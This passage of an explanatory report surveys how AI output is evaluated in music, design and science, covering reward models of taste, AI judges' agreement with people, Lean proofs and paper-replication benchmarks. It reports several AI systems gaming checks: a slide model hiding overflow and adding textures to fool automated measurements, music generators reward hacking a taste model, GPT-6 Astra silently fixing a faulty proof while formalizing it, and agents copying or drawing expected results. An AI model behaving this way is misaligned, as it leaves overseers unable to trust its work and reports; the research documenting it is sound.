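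CMI-RM matched the original experts slightly more often than other experts did. It was trained on verdicts from the same group and may have picked up their habits, so this result doesn't make it a better judge of music than a person. It also predicts one vote in four wrongly, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between two good cues. Kim, Lee and colleagues found that TuneJury's reliability depends heavily on the gap between its two scores. It was right about 46% of the time when the gap was tiny and about 97% of the time when the gap was very large.

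Other evidence that listeners agree is weaker than it looks. Yao and colleagues don't report how often the SongEval raters agreed. Huang and colleagues report that three annotators reached a majority on 88% of pairs for musicality and 76% for sound quality. If a majority means that at least two gave the same answer, random answers would produce one about 80% of the time, because annotators could choose only one clip, the other or a tie.

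Real music is a useful test of automatic judges. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), online participants answered 7,800 questions about which of two clips they preferred, and some of the clips were real tracks. The real tracks won about 59% of their comparisons, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues. On another set of clips, human raters ranked real music first, but TuneJury ranked it third of five, behind two versions of an AI generator. Most of TuneJury's training pairs contained only AI music, so it had little chance to learn what makes a human recording better. If it were used as a verifier, it could wrongly reject a composer's own work.

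### Agents that listen to their own mix

An agent that composes in steps needs a way to judge each draft before revising it. *Libretto* (2026) gives an agent based on Claude Code a text version of the notes and compares their structure with 314 real pieces in eight genres. If a draft is far more repetitive or dense than nearly all of them, the agent gets a comment in a musician's terms and tries again. By design, the system doesn't score quality. A comparison like this can catch a cue that repeats one bar 45 times, but it may also flag a piece that is unusual because it is original.

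A mixing engineer takes separate recordings and sets the volume, tone and echo of each. Koo, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Music Post-Production*, gave general AI models this job, with a finished song as a guide to style. In one version the model worked in a single pass, and in another it spent three rounds listening to its mix, writing a critique and revising. The researchers measured how far each mix was from a professional's mix of the same recordings, where lower is better, and used Audiobox to predict production quality, where higher is better.

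| Model | Distance, single pass | Distance, after critiques | Predicted quality, single pass | Predicted quality, after critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.73 | 4.79 | 6.38 | 5.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.77 | 3.73 | 6.52 | 5.67 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 3.67 | 4.53 | 6.47 | 5.55 |

Revision made nearly everything worse. An agent can notice that a vocal is too quiet without knowing which control to move or how far, and louder drums may be hiding the vocal. Koo and colleagues therefore trained a separate critic on 45,657 examples of faulty settings and their repairs. Their agent, MixAgent, corrects single tracks first, then groups such as the drums, then the full mix. The critic's corrections lowered the distance from 3.70 to 2.83, and the predicted quality of the final mix was 7.03.

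Those results come from 20 clips, and on a second collection of songs GPT-4o-audio came slightly closer to the professional mixes. Measuring distance this way also treats one professional's mix as the only right answer. A listening test avoids that problem. In a test with only 11 participants, MixAgent got higher quality ratings than all three general models.

Some evaluations use even fewer listeners. *ARRANGE* (Tan, 2026) describes an agent that arranges vocal parts, and Tan personally made the musical and listening judgments. This is sensible when developing a tool, but it is a poor way to find out whether anyone else likes the result. *RIME* (2026) instead uses about 15,000 editing examples that a program generated from rules of studio practice. A benchmark of that size can show whether an agent carries out an instruction to change the vocals, but the rules define in advance what counts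 as a good edit.

### Training a generator to please a taste model

Once a model can predict what listeners like, developers can train a music generator to score higher on it. *MusicRL* (2024) was the first large-scale attempt to do this with human feedback. It trained one version of Google's MusicLM on automatic scores for sound quality and for following the prompt. Excluding ties, listeners preferred this version to the original 83% of the time. A second version, trained with a model of users' preferences, won 74% of the time. A third combined both methods and beat each alternative more than 62% of the time.

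So optimizing against a learned model of listeners' taste can make music that people prefer, at least when the starting point leaves plenty of room for improvement. Kim, Lee and colleagues adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts to raise the music's TuneJury score. For TangoFlux, which began with a poor score of −0.98, the music also moved closer to a set of real recordings and matched its prompts better. For a small version of Stable Audio Open, which began at 0.16 and so had less room to improve, the score rose to 0.40, but the music moved away from the real recordings and matched its prompts slightly less well.

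They also had a generator make 900 clips, then retrained it on the 90 that TuneJury scored highest. With the strongest training setting, the average TuneJury score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but the distance from real music (MAD) grew from 1.76 to 2.43. When they repeated the procedure with a gentler setting, even the TuneJury score fell, and by the third round it was below its starting value. This looks like reward hacking. However, the comparison uses automatic measures, and MAD is itself a proxy, so it is unclear how much worse listeners would have found the music.

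*MR-FlowDPO* (2025) optimized for several learned scores at once and also had five people judge each pair of clips. Its win rates exclude pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, so they cover only fairly clear comparisons. In music, the excluded pairs are the ones where taste matters most.

### Musicians who revise

In every comparison so far, listeners judged a finished clip. A musician working with AI is more likely to keep the bass line, drop the drums and ask for a different ending. *IteraSong* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a music editor built for this way of working. The user types a request, listens to the result, changes it and can undo any step. The agent can edit a single bar, a section, one instrument or the whole piece. For example, the user could ask the agent to start the build-up two bars earlier and leave everything else alone. A generator that makes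 a new track from every prompt might change the melody as well.

Musicians may also care about how much of the work is theirs. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) studied musicians using a tool that suggests variations on their own material. They tended to regard the finished songs as theirs because of the effort they put in, and one said they would feel bad passing off AI work as their own. A musician might therefore reject a generated track that wins a blind comparison, or accept a weaker one they had shaped themselves. Either decision makes sense for the musician, but it is weak evidence of what an audience would prefer.

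There is little evidence that revising with AI produces better music. A convincing study would give the same brief to a single-prompt generator and to musicians revising with an agent, then have outside listeners compare the results without knowing how each was made. Arena votes on single-prompt tracks and interviews about ownership can't replace this comparison.

### Do people listen to it?

Streaming services record whether people play a song through or save it to a playlist, and either is a kind of acceptance. The most detailed public figures come from the French service Deezer. By October 2026, it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). These tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically to collect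 royalties. Across the whole catalog, 8% of streams that year were fraudulent (CelebrityAccess, *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry*, 2026).

If the fraud rate is still 85%, real people account for

3% × (1 − 0.85) = 0.45%

of all streams at most by playing AI tracks, and 0.15% if the AI share is 1%. It would be easy to conclude that listeners have rejected AI music. But Deezer removes the tracks it detects from its algorithmic recommendations and keeps them out of its editorial playlists. Most listeners never get the chance to accept or reject them, and a human musician's song would also lose plays under that policy. New uploads of any kind also compete with decades of older music, so their share of streams would be small anyway.

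The records may become harder to interpret because Deezer plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). If the unplayed tracks disappear, the average AI track left on the service will look more popular, even though listeners' judgement hasn't changed. All these figures also depend on Deezer's own detector, which the company sells to others, and any AI track the detector misses counts as human music.

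In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users said they didn't think their playlists contained any fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people had some in theirs. Many listeners had apparently saved such a track without knowing it was AI-generated, which is a kind of blind acceptance. But a single saved track is enough to put someone in the 57%, and the same people might remove it if they saw a label.

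## Design: measurable constraints and fitness for purpose

A program can check more in a design than in a piece of music, and users can test much of the rest. Suppose a town's swimming pool asks an agent for a web page that sells evening lessons to adults who can't swim. A program can check that the text is readable, that nothing overlaps, and that browsers can open the images. Users can test whether a visitor is able to find the Thursday class and book a place. It is harder to check whether the page suits its purpose. A photograph of a racer in mid-dive may be the best picture on the page and still put off adults who are embarrassed that they never learned.

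### Contrast, overlap and alignment

Text has to stand out from its background. The web standards body W3C measures this with a contrast ratio,

(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the luminance of the lighter color and *L*₂ that of the darker one. According to W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition*, luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A program divides each of a color's red, green and blue values by 255 to get *c*, converts it to ((*c* + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 (very dark values use a simpler rule), and combines the three results:

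*L* = 0.2126 *R* + 0.7152 *G* + 0.0722 *B*.

Contrast ratios range from 1 to 1 for white on white to 21 to 1 for black on white. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5 to 1, and two almost identical grays can fall on either side of that minimum.

| Gray text on white | Value of each color, out of 255 | Luminance | Contrast ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #767676 | 118 | 0.181 | 4.54 | Pass |
| #777777 | 119 | 0.184 | 4.48 | Fail |

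Hardly anyone could tell these grays apart, but every program that applies the formula gets the same result for each. Whiting's *Understanding and Evaluating WCAG Contrast Requirements* explains that large text needs a contrast ratio of only 3 to 1, so the lighter gray would pass in a headline. Text over a photograph is harder to check because the test uses the background right next to each letter, and the same line can pass over dark water and fail over a white tile.

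Code can also check overlap and alignment, using the rectangle that the browser reports for every element. Two elements overlap if their rectangles overlap both horizontally and vertically. To check alignment, the code compares the rectangles' edges. It can also confirm that the page fits a phone's width and that the images are in the right format. But designers sometimes overlap elements on purpose, such as a "New" badge on the corner of a photograph, and a strict overlap check would reject this.

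In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) built four such checks for slides. One detects empty areas by finding large regions where the brightness barely changes. The researchers compared the checks' results with faults marked by six annotators experienced in slide design, and tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on the same slides. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Fault | Code | GPT-5.2 | Coin flip |
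|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aspect ratio | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Too much empty space | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Overlapping elements | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Lopsided layout | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The code did better on every fault, but a score of 0.47 for overlap is still low.

When Pan and colleagues used these checks to train a model, it learned to get around them by hiding content that ran off the slide, so that the slide appeared to have the right proportions, and by adding textured backgrounds, so that the program did not count empty areas as empty. The researchers changed the measurements so that neither trick worked. After training, 85% of slides had the right proportions, up from 36%, and empty space and overlap each fell by more than 40%. People's average rating of the slides rose only from 3.31 to 3.56. The training evidently fixed real faults, but those faults were a fairly small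 part of what people cared about.

A page can pass all these checks and still be poor. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), agents used the application Figma to design apps and websites from 84 briefs, with 783 screens in total. On one screen, GPT-6 Astra wrote that a customer had earned four of eight rewards but drew all eight icons the same. On another, it gave the "previous" and "next" buttons identical right-pointing arrows. Neither fault breaks a rule about contrast, overlap or alignment.

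Designs can also be scored on how the file is structured. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash received similar scores for the appearance of one travel app, 19.0 and 19.4 out of 26. But for file structure, Sonnet scored 2.0 out of 2 and DeepSeek scored 0.11. Sonnet had grouped related elements, so an editor could move a whole section at once. In DeepSeek's file, the editor would have to select the pieces one by one.

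### Can a visitor book a lesson?

The pool could ask a few adults to find the Thursday class and book it, and watch where they get stuck. A small test like this catches common problems. If 30% of visitors would overlook the booking button, the chance that at least one of five testers does so is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

AI can do part of this testing. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), models judged whether web pages could perform 502 specified tasks. GPT-4.1 read the code and recognized 90% of the tasks that worked, but 28% of those it approved did not work. For an agent that operated the pages, only 18% of the tasks it approved did not work, but it recognized only 70% of the working tasks because it sometimes failed to operate a page that was fine. Each judged about 75% of all the tasks correctly.

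AI judges can also read a brief too literally. One brief asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row labeled "Presentation". Human and AI judges had the same instructions to accept equivalent features, but only the humans accepted this one.

Checking that a button works doesn't show whether people will find it. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) uses simulated users to suggest usability improvements and an AI judge to assess them. The judge, GPT-5.4, had a false positive rate of 43%, so it approved far too many suggestions. Agreement between the newer GPT-5.5 and people's majority verdicts reached a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.72 between experts. That may be good enough for choosing which changes to test on real visitors.

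### Likeness to a target

Some design jobs, such as rebuilding a web page from a screenshot or turning a drawing into a 3D part, have a right answer. A verifier can then measure how closely the result matches the target.

A copy of a web page is better checked block by block than pixel by pixel, because moving a paragraph down one line makes nearly every letter in it mismatch. The block method pairs each block of text or image in the target with its counterpart in the copy, then compares their wording, position, size and color. A copy of a solid part can be checked by surface distances, as in machining, or by dividing the volume it shares with the target by the total volume the two cover together.

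Even with a clear target, a likeness score can miss what matters. Take a steel plate of 100 × 50 × 10 mm with four bolt holes, each 6 mm wide. The holes remove 4 × π × 3² × 10 ≈ 1,131 of the plate's 50,000 cubic millimeters. A copy without any holes scores

(50,000 − 1,131) / 50,000 ≈ 97.7%,

but nobody could bolt it to anything. The verifier needs a separate check for the holes.

Likeness to an original design is the wrong measure when the brief is open. One *FigmaEval* task is an app for ordering burgers, and the brief fixes the content of each screen but not the layout. One agent showed the burger by itself with the options in a compact grid, while another put the picture and description on one card with the options in rows below. A customer could order from either layout. As with the game that an agent had to reproduce, a likeness score would penalize even a layout that improved on the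 original. Huang and colleagues therefore did not show the agents the original or use it in scoring.

An existing design can still be useful for comparison. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs from award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work. The briefs left out how the winners had solved them. Six image generators each produced a design, and an AI judge scored these and the winners separately, without knowing which was which. All six generators scored below the winners on originality, and only one, ArtArk, scored higher than them overall.

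That last result is somewhat suspect because the benchmark's code is hosted under ArtArk's name and a single AI judge gave all the scores. Human judges can be much stricter. In *BrickBench* (2026), five people familiar with LEGO compared pairs of LEGO designs, one by an agent and one by a person, and correctly identified the human design in 323 of 360 cases. The human designs showed different subjects from the agents' designs, which may have made them easier to spot, but the agents' designs also lacked the proportions and surface detail of human work.

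### How well AI judges agree with people

When there is no target, developers often use AI judges that look at screenshots or images of the finished design. Several studies have compared these judges with people. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had ten professional designers rank AI-made posters, logos, flyers and similar graphics. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 44 designers score existing web pages, and *PPTArena* (2025) had 25 experts rate edits to slides.

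| Study | What people judged | AI judge against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Pairs of interface designs | 76.6% agreement | Not given |
| Li and colleagues | 654 pairs of web pages | 70.3% agreement (best judge) | 84.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairs of graphics | 49.9% to 54.3% agreement | About 58% |
| Deng and colleagues | Scores for 1,395 web pages | Rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 (leading models) | Not given |
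| *PPTArena* | Slide edits | Correlation of 0.72 for following instructions, 0.81 for appearance | Not given |

The 58% is implied by the designers' published rankings. Random choices would give 50%. The AI judges in that study did little better, but the designers hardly agreed with each other either. The designers agreed more often, about 61% of the time, on whether the requested text appeared correctly, and least often, about 55% of the time, on color harmony.

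The large gap between *TASTE* and *FigmaEval* has several likely causes. Zhu and colleagues compared four strong image generators and tested fairly small open models as judges. Huang and colleagues compared agents of very different ability, which makes many pairs easy to judge, and averaged nine scores from three stronger models. Two of those judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the agents compared, so they scored their own work. The designers also ranked Opus first, so it probably did not win only by favoring itself.

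A detailed rubric also raised the judges' agreement with designers in *FigmaEval*, from 65.6% with only an overall score to 76.6% with 22 criteria, each with written levels of quality. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned rubrics for the Remote Labor Index because poor designs could satisfy them. These findings can both be true, because agreement on which of two designs is better doesn't show that either is fit to deliver.

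For slides, too, agreement between AI judges and people depends on how tightly the task specifies the result. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026) reports that its AI judge picked the same winner as people 96% of the time when the task was to break an existing slide into its parts, and that restyling a slide was more subjective. In *ReDeck* (2026), the judge and annotators agreed less on aesthetics than on the other three aspects tested.

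Some of the disagreement comes from bias. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two images, their judges chose the same position both times, left or right, in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. GPT-4.1 contradicted itself in about one in six web-page comparisons after a swap, nearly always by choosing the second page both times. It also relied heavily on reading the code, which a visitor to the pool's website doesn't see. With only a screenshot, its agreement with people fell from 70.3% to 60.6%.

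AI judges can also overlook damage. Deng and colleagues spoiled the spacing, text or colors of web pages, and two Qwen models gave the damaged page the same overall score as the original in 83.5% and 86.4% of cases. Leading models often recognized the worse page when they saw both versions, but even the best of them identified the damaged page, the kind of fault and its exact location in only 24.7% of cases.

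A high score on a test of taste may not reflect taste. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined their own company's pilot of 250 pairs and found that the better item was nearly always in the first position. A program that always answered "A" scored 95.6%. A hint in the file names was enough to score 91.2%. After they randomized the positions, all five AI judges still got every pair of book, brand and technical designs right, because those pairs were too easy.

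### Whose taste the public votes measure

Design Arena, founded in 2025, collects public votes on AI-made designs. Its founders complained that AI models could pass bar exams but still put white text on a white background, and that nobody had a standard for measuring taste (Y Combinator's *Design Arena*). By August 2026 the site covered websites, apps, slides, logos and 3D objects, among other things, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*. It converts votes into Elo-style ratings and treats a rating as reliable after about 200 comparisons. At that point, an average model's win rate is still uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, or roughly 50 Elo points, so a small early lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

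Design Arena's *What are you creating today?* describes the users as millions of people in more than 190 countries. These users chose to try AI design tools. They are a much broader group than professional designers, but they may include few of the adults the pool is meant to reach, and they have no reason to think about the pool's goals.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar arena in which only professional designers voted. They saw the brief, the screens and the editable files, but not the models' names. These are the top four of the eleven models and the one that came last.

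| Model | Designers' win rate | Elo | AI judges' rubric score | Score for file structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.0% | 1220 | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 1138 | 85.7% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.2% | 1077 | 81.9% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0% | 1075 | 81.6% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.4% | 701 | 68.4% | 71.4% |

These November 2026 results don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus and GPT-6 Astra are only one point apart on the rubric, but Opus's 82-point Elo lead means designers would choose its work about 62% of the time. File structure could explain part of this discrepancy, since it counts for only 4 of the rubric's 53 points and designers may care about it more.

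Experts and the public often disagree about which website is better. On WebDev Arena (now part of Text Arena, according to Epoch AI's page *Text Arena (Coding)*), users request a website and vote on two anonymous versions. Li and colleagues had two experts judge 100 pairs from WebDev Arena. The experts agreed with the original vote 53% of the time, or 77% excluding ties. They agreed with each other 65% of the time, or 91% excluding ties. The public votes may be careless, but the voters had also written the requests, so they knew things about what they wanted that the experts didn't.

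### What designers reject

Some studies ask designers which design they would use, which is closer to a client's decision than asking which looks better. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), twelve designers made 1,019 blind comparisons of sets of designs and chose the set they would hand to the client. They chose the Design Anything agent's work in 70% of comparisons with Codex, but in only 51% of those with JarvisHub, another design agent, with 12% ties.

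For each of 30 research papers, *SlideLab* (2026) had annotators choose which of four decks they would present at a real conference. The annotators often criticized the agent Manus for slides full of text. They chose Kimi Slides for only 7 of the 30 papers, and its slides were often crowded and had overlapping elements. It drew the fewest complaints about factual errors, however, so a check of the facts alone would have ranked it much higher.

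Designers also reject work for reasons that other designers don't share. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 designers judged the same 600 pairs of app screens. Two designers agreed 62.4% of the time on average (kappa 0.25). Agreement was highest on forms, at 72%, and only 54% to 57% on login screens, media players and a few others. Thirteen of the designers then explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. They disagreed about whether a screen should be calm with few options or show more information at once, and about dark and light colors, decorative pictures, and whether one button should dominate. For the pool, a calm page with one large button might suit nervous beginners, while a parent comparing class times might prefer a denser page.

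Less evidence exists about designers who revise work with an AI system. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) studied designers using AdScoreAI, a tool that scores advertisements. One designer trusted its output but still made slight adjustments. Another was confused at first because its output took a completely different direction. Some relied on the AI for effectiveness and handled aesthetics themselves. The same small edit could come from a designer who was nearly satisfied or from one who had given up their own idea because the score was high.

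### Learning taste and discovering the brief

One view is that taste is a pattern in people's choices, so a model can learn it from enough comparisons. Judging by their rankings, the designers in *TASTE* seemed to have a weak shared taste with a lot of individual variation, and they did not split into camps with opposite preferences. More data should make this kind of pattern clearer. A small model trained on the designers' choices agreed with the majority 61.1% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the best existing system.

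The trained model was about as good as another designer at predicting what the group would choose. Zhu and colleagues compare the model with a ceiling of 74.1% for a single designer, but this figure counts the designer's own vote as part of the majority. Five people choosing at random would reach 68.8% by that method. The published vote splits imply that a designer would agree with the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, if ties count as half.

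For an individual client, it may be better to predict that client's choices than the group's. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on 360 comparisons from one designer predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as much data from everyone. An agency that has worked with the pool for years might have enough of the pool's past choices to train on, but an agent on its first job would have none.

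Training can also improve the work itself. Huang and colleagues took good pages, added faults such as tiny text and uneven spacing, and trained a small Qwen model on a stronger model's repairs. Designers preferred the trained model's work to the untrained model's in 90 of 100 comparisons. The training covered 20 known kinds of fault, but not what a particular client was trying to achieve.

The opposing view is that part of the brief doesn't exist until somebody sees a draft. Benchmarks can hide this because their creators often write the brief from a finished design. Huang and colleagues extracted their requirements from completed Figma files, and Chen and colleagues started from award-winning work. In both cases, the original designer and client had already decided what the screens should contain or what the poster was for.

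The AdScoreAI study only partly supports this view. Two designers in the study said that they traditionally work with the final product in mind, and that the AI tool made people start without a clear goal. An experienced designer may therefore need fewer drafts to discover what to make than a client who can't picture the result.

The pool's manager might look at the first draft and notice that everyone in the photographs is under 30, while most people on the waiting list are over 60. Training on millions of votes could not have given the model information about the waiting list. But the model might have learned to start with a question about who the lessons were for, or to show two different photographs before designing the rest of the page.

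## Science: proofs, replications, analyses and experiments

Judgments of scientific results depend much less on the judge than judgments of music or web pages do. Whether a proof is valid or a protein attaches to its target is a matter of fact. But checking can take anywhere from a few minutes with a program to ten years in a hospital. The table orders scientific tasks by what settles them and gives rough delays.

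| What settles the question | Input | Check | Delay | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof checker | A theorem and its proof in a formal language | A program confirms every step | Minutes to hours | Whether the theorem matters |
| A computed objective | A program or a design | Software runs it and returns a score | Seconds to hours | Whether a better score is useful |
| A published result | A paper, sometimes with code and data | The agent's result has to match | Hours to days | Whether the original finding is true |
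| Expert reading | A report or a proposal | Specialists assess its claims | An hour to several weeks | Whether the claims survive a test |
| A new experiment | A hypothesis or a physical sample | Someone measures what happens | Weeks to years | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

### A proof in Lean a day later

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. OpenAI's models proved this local smoothing conjecture in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the proof was formalized in Lean the next day, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*.

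Lean is a programming language for theorems and proofs. Its checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A complete proof must contain no extra axioms and no "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step. The checker would accept an invalid proof only if it had a bug, which makes this the most reliable automatic check in science.

The checker doesn't test whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one that mathematicians care about. If someone defined "wave" to include only flat, motionless surfaces, a proof about focusing might be correct but worthless. A person therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, though not necessarily the proof.

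An AI-written proof usually comes in two versions, one in Lean and one in ordinary mathematical prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a correct Lean version doesn't guarantee a correct written one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

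They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five. The main theorem is still correct, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere has to check it by hand, because Lean has verified only the weaker, five-derivative version.

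People also have to decide whether a theorem is important, because Lean accepts correct proofs of unimportant theorems too. OpenAI quotes the mathematician Noga Alon on an earlier result by one of its models, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Alon called it an outstanding achievement because nearly everyone in the field had thought about the problem, the answer was surprising, and the proof elegantly used tools from another area.

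People take much longer than a day to make these judgments. In an earlier release, OpenAI had published over 700 pages on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. For its computer science results in October, it asked outside experts to write explanations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians find many of the AI laboratories' papers almost impenetrable. It also describes a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, which five physicists were withholding until they were convinced it was correct.

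### Searching for a better score

In some problems, the goal is to improve a number rather than prove a theorem. AlphaEvolve (2025) has a language model propose changes to a program, runs each new version, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among systems whose results software can score automatically.

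AlphaEvolve found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and a cleverer method takes seven. A program can count the multiplications and confirm that the answer is right. The count is a score with all of Wei's properties, so AlphaEvolve can try thousands of candidates without a person having to compare them.

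Somebody still has to choose the score, and improving it may not achieve the real goal. For example, a program that does fewer multiplications may not run faster if it spends more time moving data. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) also argues that discoveries made this way rarely generalize beyond the problem the system was optimizing. It points out that the method doesn't suit replicating a paper, which has no single definite score.

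### Splitting a replication into parts

A published paper does, however, give an agent results to reproduce. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. They developed each paper's rubric with its authors, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total.

Each rubric is a tree. At the top is the whole replication, below it are the paper's main contributions, and further down are requirements small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. There are three kinds of requirement:

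- Code development: the agent has written code that appears to do what the paper describes.
- Execution: the code has run.
- Result match: the output supports the paper's finding.

When the agent stops, software copies its work to a fresh machine and runs it again, so numbers that the agent merely typed into a file don't count as results. An AI judge marks each requirement as met or unmet. The requirements form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of the branches below it.

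Suppose a paper has two experiments, and the first has three times the weight of the second. Within each, the result counts for half, and writing and running the code count for a quarter each. An agent writes and runs the code for the first experiment but gets the wrong result, for a score of 50%. For the second, it only writes the code and scores 25%. Its overall score is

(3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4 ≈ 44%,

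even though it has replicated nothing. A scientist who wants to know whether the finding holds would learn nothing from this score.

The best agent in 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours (best of three attempts), while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge on five replications that people had graded. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. It cost about $66 per replication, while a human expert could need tens of hours to grade one. They also offer a cheaper version of the test in which the judge only reads the code, but code that looks right often fails to produce the result. o1's scores on this version had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test.

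Current agents show the same weakness. *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) extends replication to 12 research areas. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.08%, but scored above 90% on only 13 of 93 tasks. Across all the agents tested, average scores were about 62% for both modeling and execution, but 42.91% for validation, which covers reproducing a paper's key results.

### Matching a single number

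In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test. They chose one number in advance from each of 100 papers, such as an accuracy of 79.42% at classifying satellite images, and the agent had to reproduce it within a tolerance. An AI auditor then traced the agent's number back to the run that produced it. The agent scored zero if it had copied the number from the paper. The auditor's verdicts on which papers the agents had reproduced had an F1 score of 0.82 against human graders' verdicts.

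| What the original authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

The agents in this study used fairly small or inexpensive models, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the strongest current models might do better. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced about 93% of a set of 59 papers on computational quantum science. But experts had first corrected errors in the papers and excluded one paper they couldn't fix. Without those corrections, an agent could have repeated an experiment faithfully and still failed to match the published number because that number was wrong.

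Outside a cleaned benchmark, a mismatch is hard to interpret. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier effort in which people tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%). The other papers could have contained false findings or just left out a necessary detail.

A matching graph can also mislead, since an agent can produce one by drawing the expected curve. Falck and colleagues' judge therefore compares the graphs, checks whether the experiment tests the paper's claim, and checks whether the agent took shortcuts. Even a perfect replication on the same data can repeat a mistake in the original study, and detecting it usually requires new data.

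### Experts checking an agent's report

When an agent analyzes data to find something new, there is no published number to compare its result with. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that gets a dataset and a research objective, then works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its final reports cites a paper or an analysis.

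To measure accuracy, the researchers gave scientists 102 statements from three reports, without the supporting code or citations. The scientists did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The counts below are derived from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
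| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret findings in light of the literature, so they are usually the most interesting, but they are also the least reliable. The sample includes only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

In one of Kosmos's own case studies, a correct calculation led to an unsupported conclusion. Kosmos found no strong correlation between certain molecules in the brains of cooled mice and the raw materials for making them, and concluded that the brain was recycling the molecules instead of making new ones. But the dataset held only the amount of each chemical at one moment, and measuring how fast a pathway works requires data over time. Rerunning the code would confirm the correlations without revealing this problem.

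A report with 34 statements contains about seven wrong ones at this error rate, and the reader doesn't know which. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an analysis takes a scientist two hours and a paper 15 minutes. If each statement needs its own check, the 55 data statements and 28 literature statements would take

55 × 2 + 28 × 0.25 = 117 hours,

or 39 hours per report, before anyone looks at the synthesis. The collaborating scientists estimated that one run did about six months of their work, so a week of checking could still be worthwhile.

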